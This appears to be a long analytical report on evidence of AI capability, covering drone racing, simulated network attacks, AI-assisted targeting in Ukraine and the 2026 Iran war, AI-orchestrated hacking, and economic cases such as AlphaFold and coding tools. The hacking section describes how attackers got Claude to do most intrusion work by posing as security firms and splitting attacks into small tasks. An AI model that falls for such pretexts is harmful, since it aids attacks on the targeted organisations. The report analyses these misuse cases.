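Drone racing pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues used real aircraft to race a narrow system called Swift against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races, beat each champion more often than it lost, and set the fastest lap by about half a second.

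The fastest lap is better evidence of Swift's speed than the number of races it won, because a racer no better than its opponents would win at least that many about a fifth of the time. Swift knew the course in advance and had trained on a simulation of it, while the champions had a week to practise. Swift also reacted faster than a person can and had a motion sensor, while its opponents, on the ground, couldn't feel their drones move. But its camera delivered fewer images per second than theirs. Swift lost ten races, eight because of collisions and two because it was slower.

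In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former champions of a professional league. It flew with a single forward-facing camera. Because its developers didn't run the event, the result is a better test than Swift's of whether the skill holds up in conditions the developers don't control. But a race course has gates in known places, and nobody jams the drones or shoots at them.

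### A simulated network attack

The flying systems are narrow, but the best performers in cyber tests are general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

| Model tested in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
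|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| A later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not compared here |

All three came before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classes as Critical for cybersecurity. The scores show fast improvement by models that people also use for office work, but they can't show that a model beats the best human attackers, because the human figure is an estimate of time and not the result of a contest.

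The simulated network had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Even a modest defence could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success over 32 steps. For example, if defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, an attacker that would otherwise succeed 60 percent of the time would succeed about 12 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real defenders could be much better or worse than that and an attacker might find a shorter route.

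### Planning and command

Evidence on military planning is thin. The most relevant trials are the US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025, in which software and military personnel worked on the same command problems. The Air Force reported that in the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were viable. The best software worked up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of its plans were viable.

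This comparison may exaggerate the software's lead because it sets the best software against people's typical results. The Air Force also judged the plans itself, and nobody carried them out against an enemy. In Mazarr's scenarios, described earlier, the opponents did respond, but the models played each other rather than staff officers. In a convincing trial, experienced commanders and AI systems would play the same long wargame many times, from both sides, and the judges wouldn't know which players were AI systems.

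### From an engagement to a campaign

| Contest | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated dogfight | Destroying the opponent within 300 seconds | Missiles, other aircraft, faulty sensor data |
| Drone race | Passing all the gates first | Unknown courses, jamming, attack |
| Network attack | Completing 32 steps | Defenders, consequences of being noticed |
| Planning exercise | Producing a plan that judges accept | The enemy's response |

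In each contest, the organisers set the goal and rules beforehand, and the competitors learn the result quickly. These conditions especially suit reinforcement learning, the method behind Falco and Swift, in which a system improves by trial and error. DeMay and colleagues explain that their simulator ran much faster than real time and that its fixed rules were easy to turn into rewards. Pope and colleagues still had to add rewards for intermediate achievements, because an untrained agent might never score a hit and so never learn how.

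A war offers much less to learn from than the billions of examples Falco could practise on, and it can't be repeated. Governments change their aims, enemies change their tactics, and commanders may not find out for months whether a decision was right. An AI planner could train in simulated campaigns, but it would learn to beat the enemy that the simulation's designers had imagined. Tim Grayson, then a director at DARPA, made a similar distinction in 2020, telling Aviation Week that dogfighting was a "closed-world problem" suited to AI, while battle management was still a long way off for machines.

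Winning one kind of engagement can also matter little if that kind is rare. Suppose an AI pilot wins 90 percent of dogfights, only a tenth of air engagements are dogfights, and the two sides are evenly matched in the rest. The AI's side then wins 54 percent of all engagements. If each defeat means the loss of one aircraft, a rival with about 17 percent more aircraft can make up for its extra losses. The rival could reduce the AI's advantage further by avoiding dogfights. If the AI won 90 percent of every kind of engagement, the rival would need nine times as many aircraft. This difference helps explain why the newer tests concentrate on longer ranges.

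Over a campaign, software has an advantage that a short contest can't measure. An air force that loses an expert pilot needs years to train another, but it can copy a good agent onto every suitable aircraft. Tseng makes this argument for Shield AI's product, and it doesn't depend on his 99.9 percent figure. An agent no better than an average pilot could be valuable to a country with more aircraft than trained crews. The country would still need fuel, missiles and replacement aircraft, and people or other systems to decide where to send them.

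## Evidence from wars and cyber operations

In a war, AI systems face jamming, deception and an enemy who changes methods, none of which the contests above tested properly. But AI's effect is hard to isolate because the same battle can't be fought again without it. Most of the figures also come from armies, manufacturers and AI companies with an interest in the answer. The best-documented cases are Ukraine's attack drones, the US and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, and several hacking campaigns in which AI did most of the work.

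### Drones that steer the last kilometre

Many attack drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters carrying explosives, which a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, explains why most of their attacks fail. Russian jammers block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, hills and buildings can cut the link, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late.

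Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone for the last part of its flight. The pilot finds a target and flips a switch, and the software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. In combat it can recognise targets from about a kilometre away on average, so it can take control before the drone reaches the jammed area. This is narrow AI, usually a small model running on a cheap chip. One Ukrainian company's module costs $50 to $100.

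According to Bondar, guidance raises the share of attacks that hit from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These rates come from interviews, not a trial. Several people in different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the software. Units may also save guided drones for the targets that suit them best, such as large vehicles.

The gain also depends on the pilot. Highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so the software may only double their success rate, while it makes an ordinary pilot about five times as successful. That is valuable to an army short of people, because soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day.

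Automatic guidance can steer a drone to a tank but not necessarily to the weak part of its armour, so a hit doesn't always destroy the target. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a Russian drone team hiding in a building near the village of Borysivka. Two pilots failed because jamming brought their drones down. A third switched a drone called Bumblebee to automatic guidance, lost contact with it near the ground, and still hit the building. It isn't clear whether the explosion hurt anyone, but the pilot expected the team to move.

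### How many drones one target takes

If each drone has an independent chance p of hitting, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average. For at least a 90 percent chance of one or more hits, it needs n drones, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.1.

| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 40% (skilled pilot) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% (with guidance) | 1.3 | 2 |

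The averages fit CSIS's report that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. The last column probably understates the advantage of guidance, because attempts by ordinary drones aren't independent. A jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the ones that follow.

Once drones hit more often, another constraint, such as reconnaissance, limits the damage they do. Suppose a unit gets 200 drones a month. At a 15 percent hit rate it scores 30 hits, and at 75 percent it could score 150. But if its scouts find only 100 targets worth attacking, it scores 100 hits and has about 67 drones left over. Improving guidance further would save drones but not destroy more targets, so the unit would gain more from better reconnaissance.

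Reconnaissance drones are also in short supply. In a 2024 demonstration, a V-BAT surveillance drone running Shield AI's software flew about 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a battery of Russian air defence missiles, which Ukrainian rockets then struck. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the drones, but the company could build only 120 a year. Long-range strikes are limited by planning as well. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, told Bondar that each mission has a 15-to-20-page plan. People still fly the Lyutyi on most of its final approaches.

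The largest limit in 2024 was the number of guided drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 that year, out of nearly 2 million drones. If every drone had flown, with hit rates of 75 percent for guided drones and 15 percent for the rest, guidance would have added about 6,000 hits to roughly 300,000, an increase of 2 percent.

Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks far too high. If the number of drones stayed the same and guided ones were three or four times as likely to hit, hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. In January 2026 VTC News reported that drones flown entirely by people were still numerous and caused most of the casualties.

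### Cables, decoys and copies

Ukraine has also countered jamming without AI, by using fibre-optic drones. These trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 percent. The cable keeps the pilot in control and needs no training data, but it doesn't make the pilot more skilful. Fibre-optic drones are therefore a strong alternative to AI terminal guidance, for which resistance to jamming was the main justification.

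Russia uses decoys and camouflage as well as jammers. A model that worked last season may therefore fail this season, so Ukrainian companies retrain their models on recent footage. CSIS reports that either side can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much slower to copy. Russian specialists have already taken apart a captured Bumblebee. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), both countries have been increasing their work on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023.

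Equipment that doesn't adapt loses its value quickly. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming badly disrupted it. Skydio's teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that can resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation.

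By 2026 some drones were also finding their own targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites analysts who spoke to the BBC about the Hornet, a drone Ukraine can launch by the hundred towards an area more than 100 miles away. The drones then look for Russian military vehicles, which their software learned to recognise from thousands of hours of footage. The analysts say this is pushing Russian supply lines back, but they give no hit rate. Experts interviewed in September for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still didn't expect operators to disappear soon, partly because a drone that made a navigation error on a long flight could attack civilians or its own side.

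### Faster targeting against Iran

The United States has used AI mainly to help its forces choose targets faster. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest and rank targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

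Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said warnings of threats now reached pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These are the armed forces' own claims. The claim about warnings is easy to believe because delay was the whole problem and a pilot can act on a warning immediately. The number of targets is harder to attribute to AI because it also depended on how many aircraft and missiles the United States and Israel had.

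Preparation also contributed to the opening pace. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says that Maven had produced hundreds of possible targets while the military was still preparing. After the first day, the average fell to about 320 targets a day, less than a third of the opening rate.

When software produces targets faster, human review becomes the step most likely to fail. If a careful check takes one hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 people an eight-hour shift, however fast the software is. If the list grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the review time. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that reviewers' time was already "exceedingly small".

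The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. The reports attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon hasn't released its own investigation. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know what part his company's model Claude had played. So there is still no way to tell whether better software, newer data or slower review would have prevented the strike.

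A second error could have started a larger war. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* recounts a CNN report that AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake only after moving forces to compel an inspection of the ship.

Two cases can't show whether Maven makes more mistakes than human analysts do. A US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, without any AI targeting software. But even if the error rate stays the same, more strikes mean more mistakes. At a 1 percent error rate, 13,000 strikes would include 130 mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that many civilian deaths from such mistakes come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that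 copies existing procedures can speed up those errors.

### More targets without a settlement

Cooper says the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. The political result was much weaker. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz.

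According to Axios, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on, but with few targets left, choosing them faster could help little. O'Connor points out that the United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea and Vietnam, where it got less decisive results. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

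Israel has used AI-assisted targeting for years. Brennan names two of its systems, Gospel and Lavender, which combine intelligence and recommend targets. Israel hasn't published their error rates, so their accuracy is even harder to judge than Maven's. In Gaza, too, having many targets didn't get Israel the political result it wanted. Hamas still controlled part of the territory when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

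These outcomes show that choosing targets quickly wasn't the main obstacle to ending either war, though the software may still have done its job.

### What the language models did

Maven contained a general-purpose model, though it isn't one itself. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. The Washington Post's sources said the combined system suggested targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them and assessed the damage afterwards. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. US forces had also used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, though the reports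 don't make clear what it did.

Although this work has deadly consequences, most of it is reading, sorting, comparing and summarising, which language models do well. Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a summary of a BBC investigation, reports that analysts opened satellite images and drone footage in Maven and then gave them to language models, which identified targets and wrote summaries for senior officers.

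The language models were therefore added on top of specialised systems and mostly didn't replace them. The Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis programs, but Maven is a platform that connects many tools. In Ukraine, small specialised models still guide drones because a large language model wouldn't fit on a $50 module. General-purpose models have advanced most in analysis and planning, and Pruet and colleagues expect them to take over more specialised functions.

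Some of the AI tools made a task much faster but saved little time overall. The US command that moves troops and cargo built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the war, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, and about half are still in use. One of them wrote a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four to five hours of staff time. That is roughly a thousand times faster, but if the commander needs one summary a day, it saves less than one person's working day. The speed of building the tools may have mattered more, because staff could bring engineers a new problem and have a prototype within 24 hours. All these figures come from one official.

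The Pentagon also changed AI models during the war. Hours before the bombing started, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official said in June that the strikes on Iran had used xAI's model Grok, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models. The BBC's sources said the military kept using Anthropic's Claude for operations related to Iran until shortly before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using the model.

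The switch took about seven months and was difficult because Claude was deeply embedded in Maven, but it suggests that no single company's model was indispensable. Opponents can also get these models. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's finding that a user linked to Iran tried to use Claude to target US naval forces, so both sides of the war had access to the same model, at least for a time.

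### Hacking with most of the work automated

Models have done a larger share of the work in hacking than in any of these military operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. They persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

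Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding flaws, writing attack code, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In a typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks.

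The group attacked about 30 organisations but got into only a handful. Claude's reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check everything in them. They mostly used standard, freely available tools. The campaign is good evidence that a general-purpose model can do a great deal of hacking cheaply, but not that the model was superhuman at hacking.

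Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that every class of attacker Anthropic investigated had adopted this way of working.

| Attackers | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work | A handful of intrusions from about 30 targets |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | Work at every stage, including rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records |
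| Suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters, 2026 | Nearly all the work in one theft | Login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |

The Russian case links hacking to the drone war. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. Encryption protects the code on a captured drone, but it helps little if the enemy can steal the files from the company that wrote the software.

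Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems rather than for technical skill. CyberScoop summarises the report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, which goes a little too far. States still have more staff, more patience and better knowledge of which secrets are worth stealing.

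Anthropic's evidence is biased because the company sees only attackers who use Claude, publishes the cases it finds most notable, and sells products for defence against such attacks. It also cannot show how much these groups would have stolen without AI. But it has little commercial reason to exaggerate how useful its product is to criminals.

### Engagements, lasting edges and decisive advantage

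Narrow AI is already enough to win single engagements, because an AI-guided drone can hit a target that jamming would otherwise protect. This holds even if the real hit rate is well below 70 percent. In hacking, general-purpose models that are neither superhuman nor close to AGI have been enough for individual break-ins.

A lasting advantage is much harder to get, because opponents copy what works. Suppose Ukraine and Russia each launch 1,000 drones a month. If only Ukraine has guidance, it scores 750 hits to Russia's 150. Once Russia copies the guidance, each side scores 750, so Ukraine loses its advantage and both armies lose far more vehicles than when neither had guidance.

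The known delays in copying are short. Armies copied drone hardware in weeks, and the hacking method Anthropic described in November 2025 had spread to criminals and other states by the following August. Software took longer to copy, but no source gives a reliable figure. A country can stay ahead if it improves faster than its enemy copies. If copying takes six months and a real improvement comes every three months, the leader stays two versions ahead. But the advantage then comes from the engineers, factories and soldiers that keep producing improvements, not from any one superhuman skill.

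Nothing in these wars or cyber operations comes close to a decisive strategic advantage. Iran is much weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons, yet months of AI-assisted bombing didn't settle the war. The hackers stole secrets and money but didn't disable a country. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that either AI was not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power or nobody had found the right way to use it.

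This evidence is weaker for hacking than for targeting. Faster targeting had a fair test against Iran, where its limits were mostly political, but the strongest hacking models have had no comparable public test. Anthropic's 2026 report describes no misuse of the company's most capable models except one case of copying a model's abilities, and governments have reason to keep their best cyberweapons secret.

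## Evidence from narrow systems at work in the economy

AI's contribution is easier to measure in industry than in war, because firms repeat the same tasks and keep records. In several lines of work, a machine has been better than people at one task, or close to it, for long enough that the economic effects can be seen. The gains range from almost nothing to substantial, depending heavily on what people still have to do after the machine has finished.

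### Chess and high-speed trading

Chess engines have been stronger than every human for about twenty years but have added almost nothing to economic output. Players use them to prepare for games, and chess websites use them to catch cheats. A perfect engine would add little more, because audiences want to watch people play and no other industry needs chess moves.

Economists have estimated how much high-speed traders earn from speed alone. When news changes a share's value, the old offers to buy and sell it stay on the exchange for an instant, and the fastest trading program can accept them before their owners cancel. Ordinary exchange records don't show who lost such a race, so Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), used 43 days of complete message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts.

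"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports about one race a minute between high-speed traders for each large company's shares. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. The average prize was tiny, but the paper's estimate of the total at stake in the world's stock markets is about $5 billion a year.

Most of this money comes from other investors, who lose about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Prices would have adjusted a few millionths of a second later anyway, so the winner's speed produces almost nothing of value. The economists calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. Their estimate covers only the races, and automated trading may have lowered trading costs in other ways.

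### Weather forecasts

In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. In February 2025 the Centre put its own AI model into official service. The Centre says this model is up to 20 percent more accurate than its conventional forecast on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

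The saving is smaller than it sounds, because running the forecast is only part of the work. The AI model starts from an estimate of the current weather that the older, physics-based system produces. The Centre therefore still needs the satellites, weather balloons and supercomputers used to make that estimate. It also still runs the older system, which gives finer detail.

A better forecast has economic value only if it changes what somebody does. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, but that figure does not measure how much they benefited. Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested an earlier kind of monsoon forecast in a randomised trial across 250 Indian villages. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on supplies such as seed.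 A small improvement in accuracy matters only where it would change decisions like these. Similarly, a better wind forecast saves an electricity grid money only if its operators keep fewer backup power stations running.

### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years machines would read scans better. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that an AI system diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in its experiment. But seeing the system's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

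Demand for radiologists has meanwhile grown. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Average pay was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over the same period, so real pay rose much less, but there was no sign of the collapse that Hinton's advice implied.

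Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans and talking to patients and other doctors. If AI did all the interpretation instantly, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). If readings became cheaper, hospitals might order more scans, which would keep radiologists just as busy.

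A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening got better results by changing how radiologists worked. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. The trial covered more than 100,000 women, and an AI system scored the scans of half of them for risk. Two radiologists then read only the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44 percent, and the radiologists found 29 percent more cancers. American radiologists who get an AI opinion but still have to read every scan can't save nearly as much time.

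### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with crash rates for human drivers on similar roads and found 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. They compared Waymo with typical drivers rather than the best ones, so the result doesn't establish superhuman driving in the strict sense. Waymo also did the study itself, though police and insurance records make crashes harder to hide than most kinds of AI error.

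Safe driving hasn't yet made Waymo clearly profitable. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, but the group of experimental businesses that includes it had revenue of about $1.6 billion and an operating loss of about $4.4 billion in 2024. A price survey in San Francisco in spring 2025 found that an average Waymo ride cost about $20, compared with roughly $15 for Uber.

Those figures are old, and the service has grown several-fold since, but they show that removing the driver saves a large cost and adds others. The company has to buy the cars and their sensors, clean and charge them, and pay staff to help remotely when a car gets stuck. It also needs permission to operate in each new place. Most of these costs per ride should fall as the fleet grows, so driverless taxis may eventually be much cheaper than ordinary ones, though that would come years after the software could drive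 safely.

### AlphaFold and biological research

AlphaFold is the best case for measuring what a narrow scientific system does, because it performs one well-defined task and its results arrived suddenly. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists had published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures for free, most of them close to laboratory accuracy. Fortune (2025) reports that many universities now teach biology graduate students to use AlphaFold as a standard tool.

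Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, checked every structure in the public archive and found that the rate at which laboratories solved structures by experiment hardly changed afterwards. Leading journals also kept publishing such work at the same pace.

Many of these scientists were using AlphaFold in their experiments. X-ray measurements of a protein are easier to interpret with a rough starting model of its shape, which researchers used to take from a similar protein whose structure was already known. AlphaFold can supply a starting model when there is no such protein. By the end of the study, it supplied more than half of the reported starting models for proteins without a close known relative, compared with 10 percent for other proteins.

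Hill and Stein warn that the steady number of experiments may be inefficient. Tenured scientists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, or they may not yet trust the predictions.

AlphaFold's effect on other biological research was larger. Before its release, only about 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a carefully maintained database had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold provided much more new information about the other 92 percent. Hill and Stein compared growth in the number of papers on the two groups, leaving out papers that only reported structures. Relative to papers on proteins that already had a structure, papers on the others increased by 16 to 25 percent over the whole period and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

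The two groups had grown at similar rates before the release, so AlphaFold is the likely cause. Papers on previously unsolved proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold. But the comparison can't show total research output. If a researcher dropped a well-known protein to study an obscure one, the relative gain would rise without any extra research. The growth also started from a low base, since solved proteins averaged 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones. AlphaFold changed what biologists study and may also have increased how much they discover.

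Google DeepMind (2025) is more favourable, reporting that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. The figure comes from an Innovation Growth Lab analysis of 5 million papers, patents and other records, which Google DeepMind supported. The total number of structures could still be flat, because AlphaFold users might have submitted more than other researchers anyway. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

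### From protein shapes to medicines

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so many people hoped that AlphaFold would speed up drug discovery. An early step is to test whether small molecules bind to a target protein. Hill and Stein found no significant increase, over the first three years, in published tests on the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private, so they could have missed a moderate increase. Innovation Growth Lab looked at patents, clinical articles and research on disease, and found only a "moderate and mixed" effect.

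A company can't learn from a protein's predicted shape whether blocking the protein would help patients. Biologists first have to learn what the protein does, which may be why basic research changed before drug research did. The company then has to find a molecule that binds to the protein, reaches the right part of the body and isn't toxic, and then test it on people for years. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

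Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun off in 2021 to design drugs, shows how long it can take to reach human trials. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected trials to begin by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that nobody has yet taken any of the company's drugs and that several candidates are in the final studies required before a company can apply to start human trials. On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and said it was still moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials".

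The company has also had to build much more than AlphaFold. Its newer system predicts how tightly a molecule will bind and finds places on a protein where a drug could attach. The company says this system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases. Outside investors have now put in about $7.7 billion, which reflects their expectations for the technology rather than its results so far.

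Other AI-designed drugs are further along. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease, gave encouraging results in a 71-patient trial published in 2025. A trial that small can't establish that a drug works, and rentosertib's progress is not evidence about AlphaFold.

### From code to finished software

Programmers adopted AI early, so its effect should appear first in software. The latest coding tools use general-purpose models, so studies of them measure one strong skill of a general system rather than a narrow system.

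In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted output at successive stages: commits, which are saved sets of changes; pull requests, which ask other people to review changes and add them to the project; and releases, which are packaged versions for users.

The economists matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They compared how far each developer's output rose above its earlier average. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

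| Stage | Autocomplete, which suggests code as people type | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding autonomous agents, which work without supervision and submit finished changes, brings the total gain in commits to 180 percent. The total gain in releases is 30 percent, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the study has no separate estimate of releases for these agents. A fairer comparison leaves the agents out and still shows a very large drop, from a gain of about 140 percent in commits to 30 percent in releases.

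The percentages also overstate the effect on total output, because they average individual developers' percentage gains, which were largest among the least active. With the agents that work alongside people, commits rose 217 percent in the least active quarter and 62 percent in the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 32, their average gain is 130 percent, but their combined commits rise only 67 percent.

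Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To check this, the economists ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent gain in commits. Even if that entire gain were bias, most of the 109 percent gain from agents would remain.

Between the code and the release, people have to decide what to build, fit the changes together, review them and judge whether the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of material from the stage before and people's effort. The autocomplete results fit best if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25 and if 1 percent more material adds about 0.75 percent to a stage's output. There are five stages after writing code. If people's effort at those stages stays the same, these values imply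 that an unlimited supply of code would multiply releases by

(1 − 0.75⁵)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.09.

Autocomplete's measured gain of 10 percent is already about that large, so on these numbers, writing code even faster would add almost nothing. Agents did better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is very simple, as its makers stress, and it ignores the time that developers can shift from writing code to reviewing it.

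### More apps, but the same amount of use

The releases may not be worth much to users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Releases of Android apps and Chrome extensions increased too. But the total use of each month's new products in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

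The economists conclude that the extra apps haven't given consumers much, even by offering a few people something that suits them better. This conclusion goes a little too far. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent, the number with at least ten would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. People might be dividing the same amount of attention among apps they like better. New apps may also need more than three months to find users. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

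### One company's attempt to double its output

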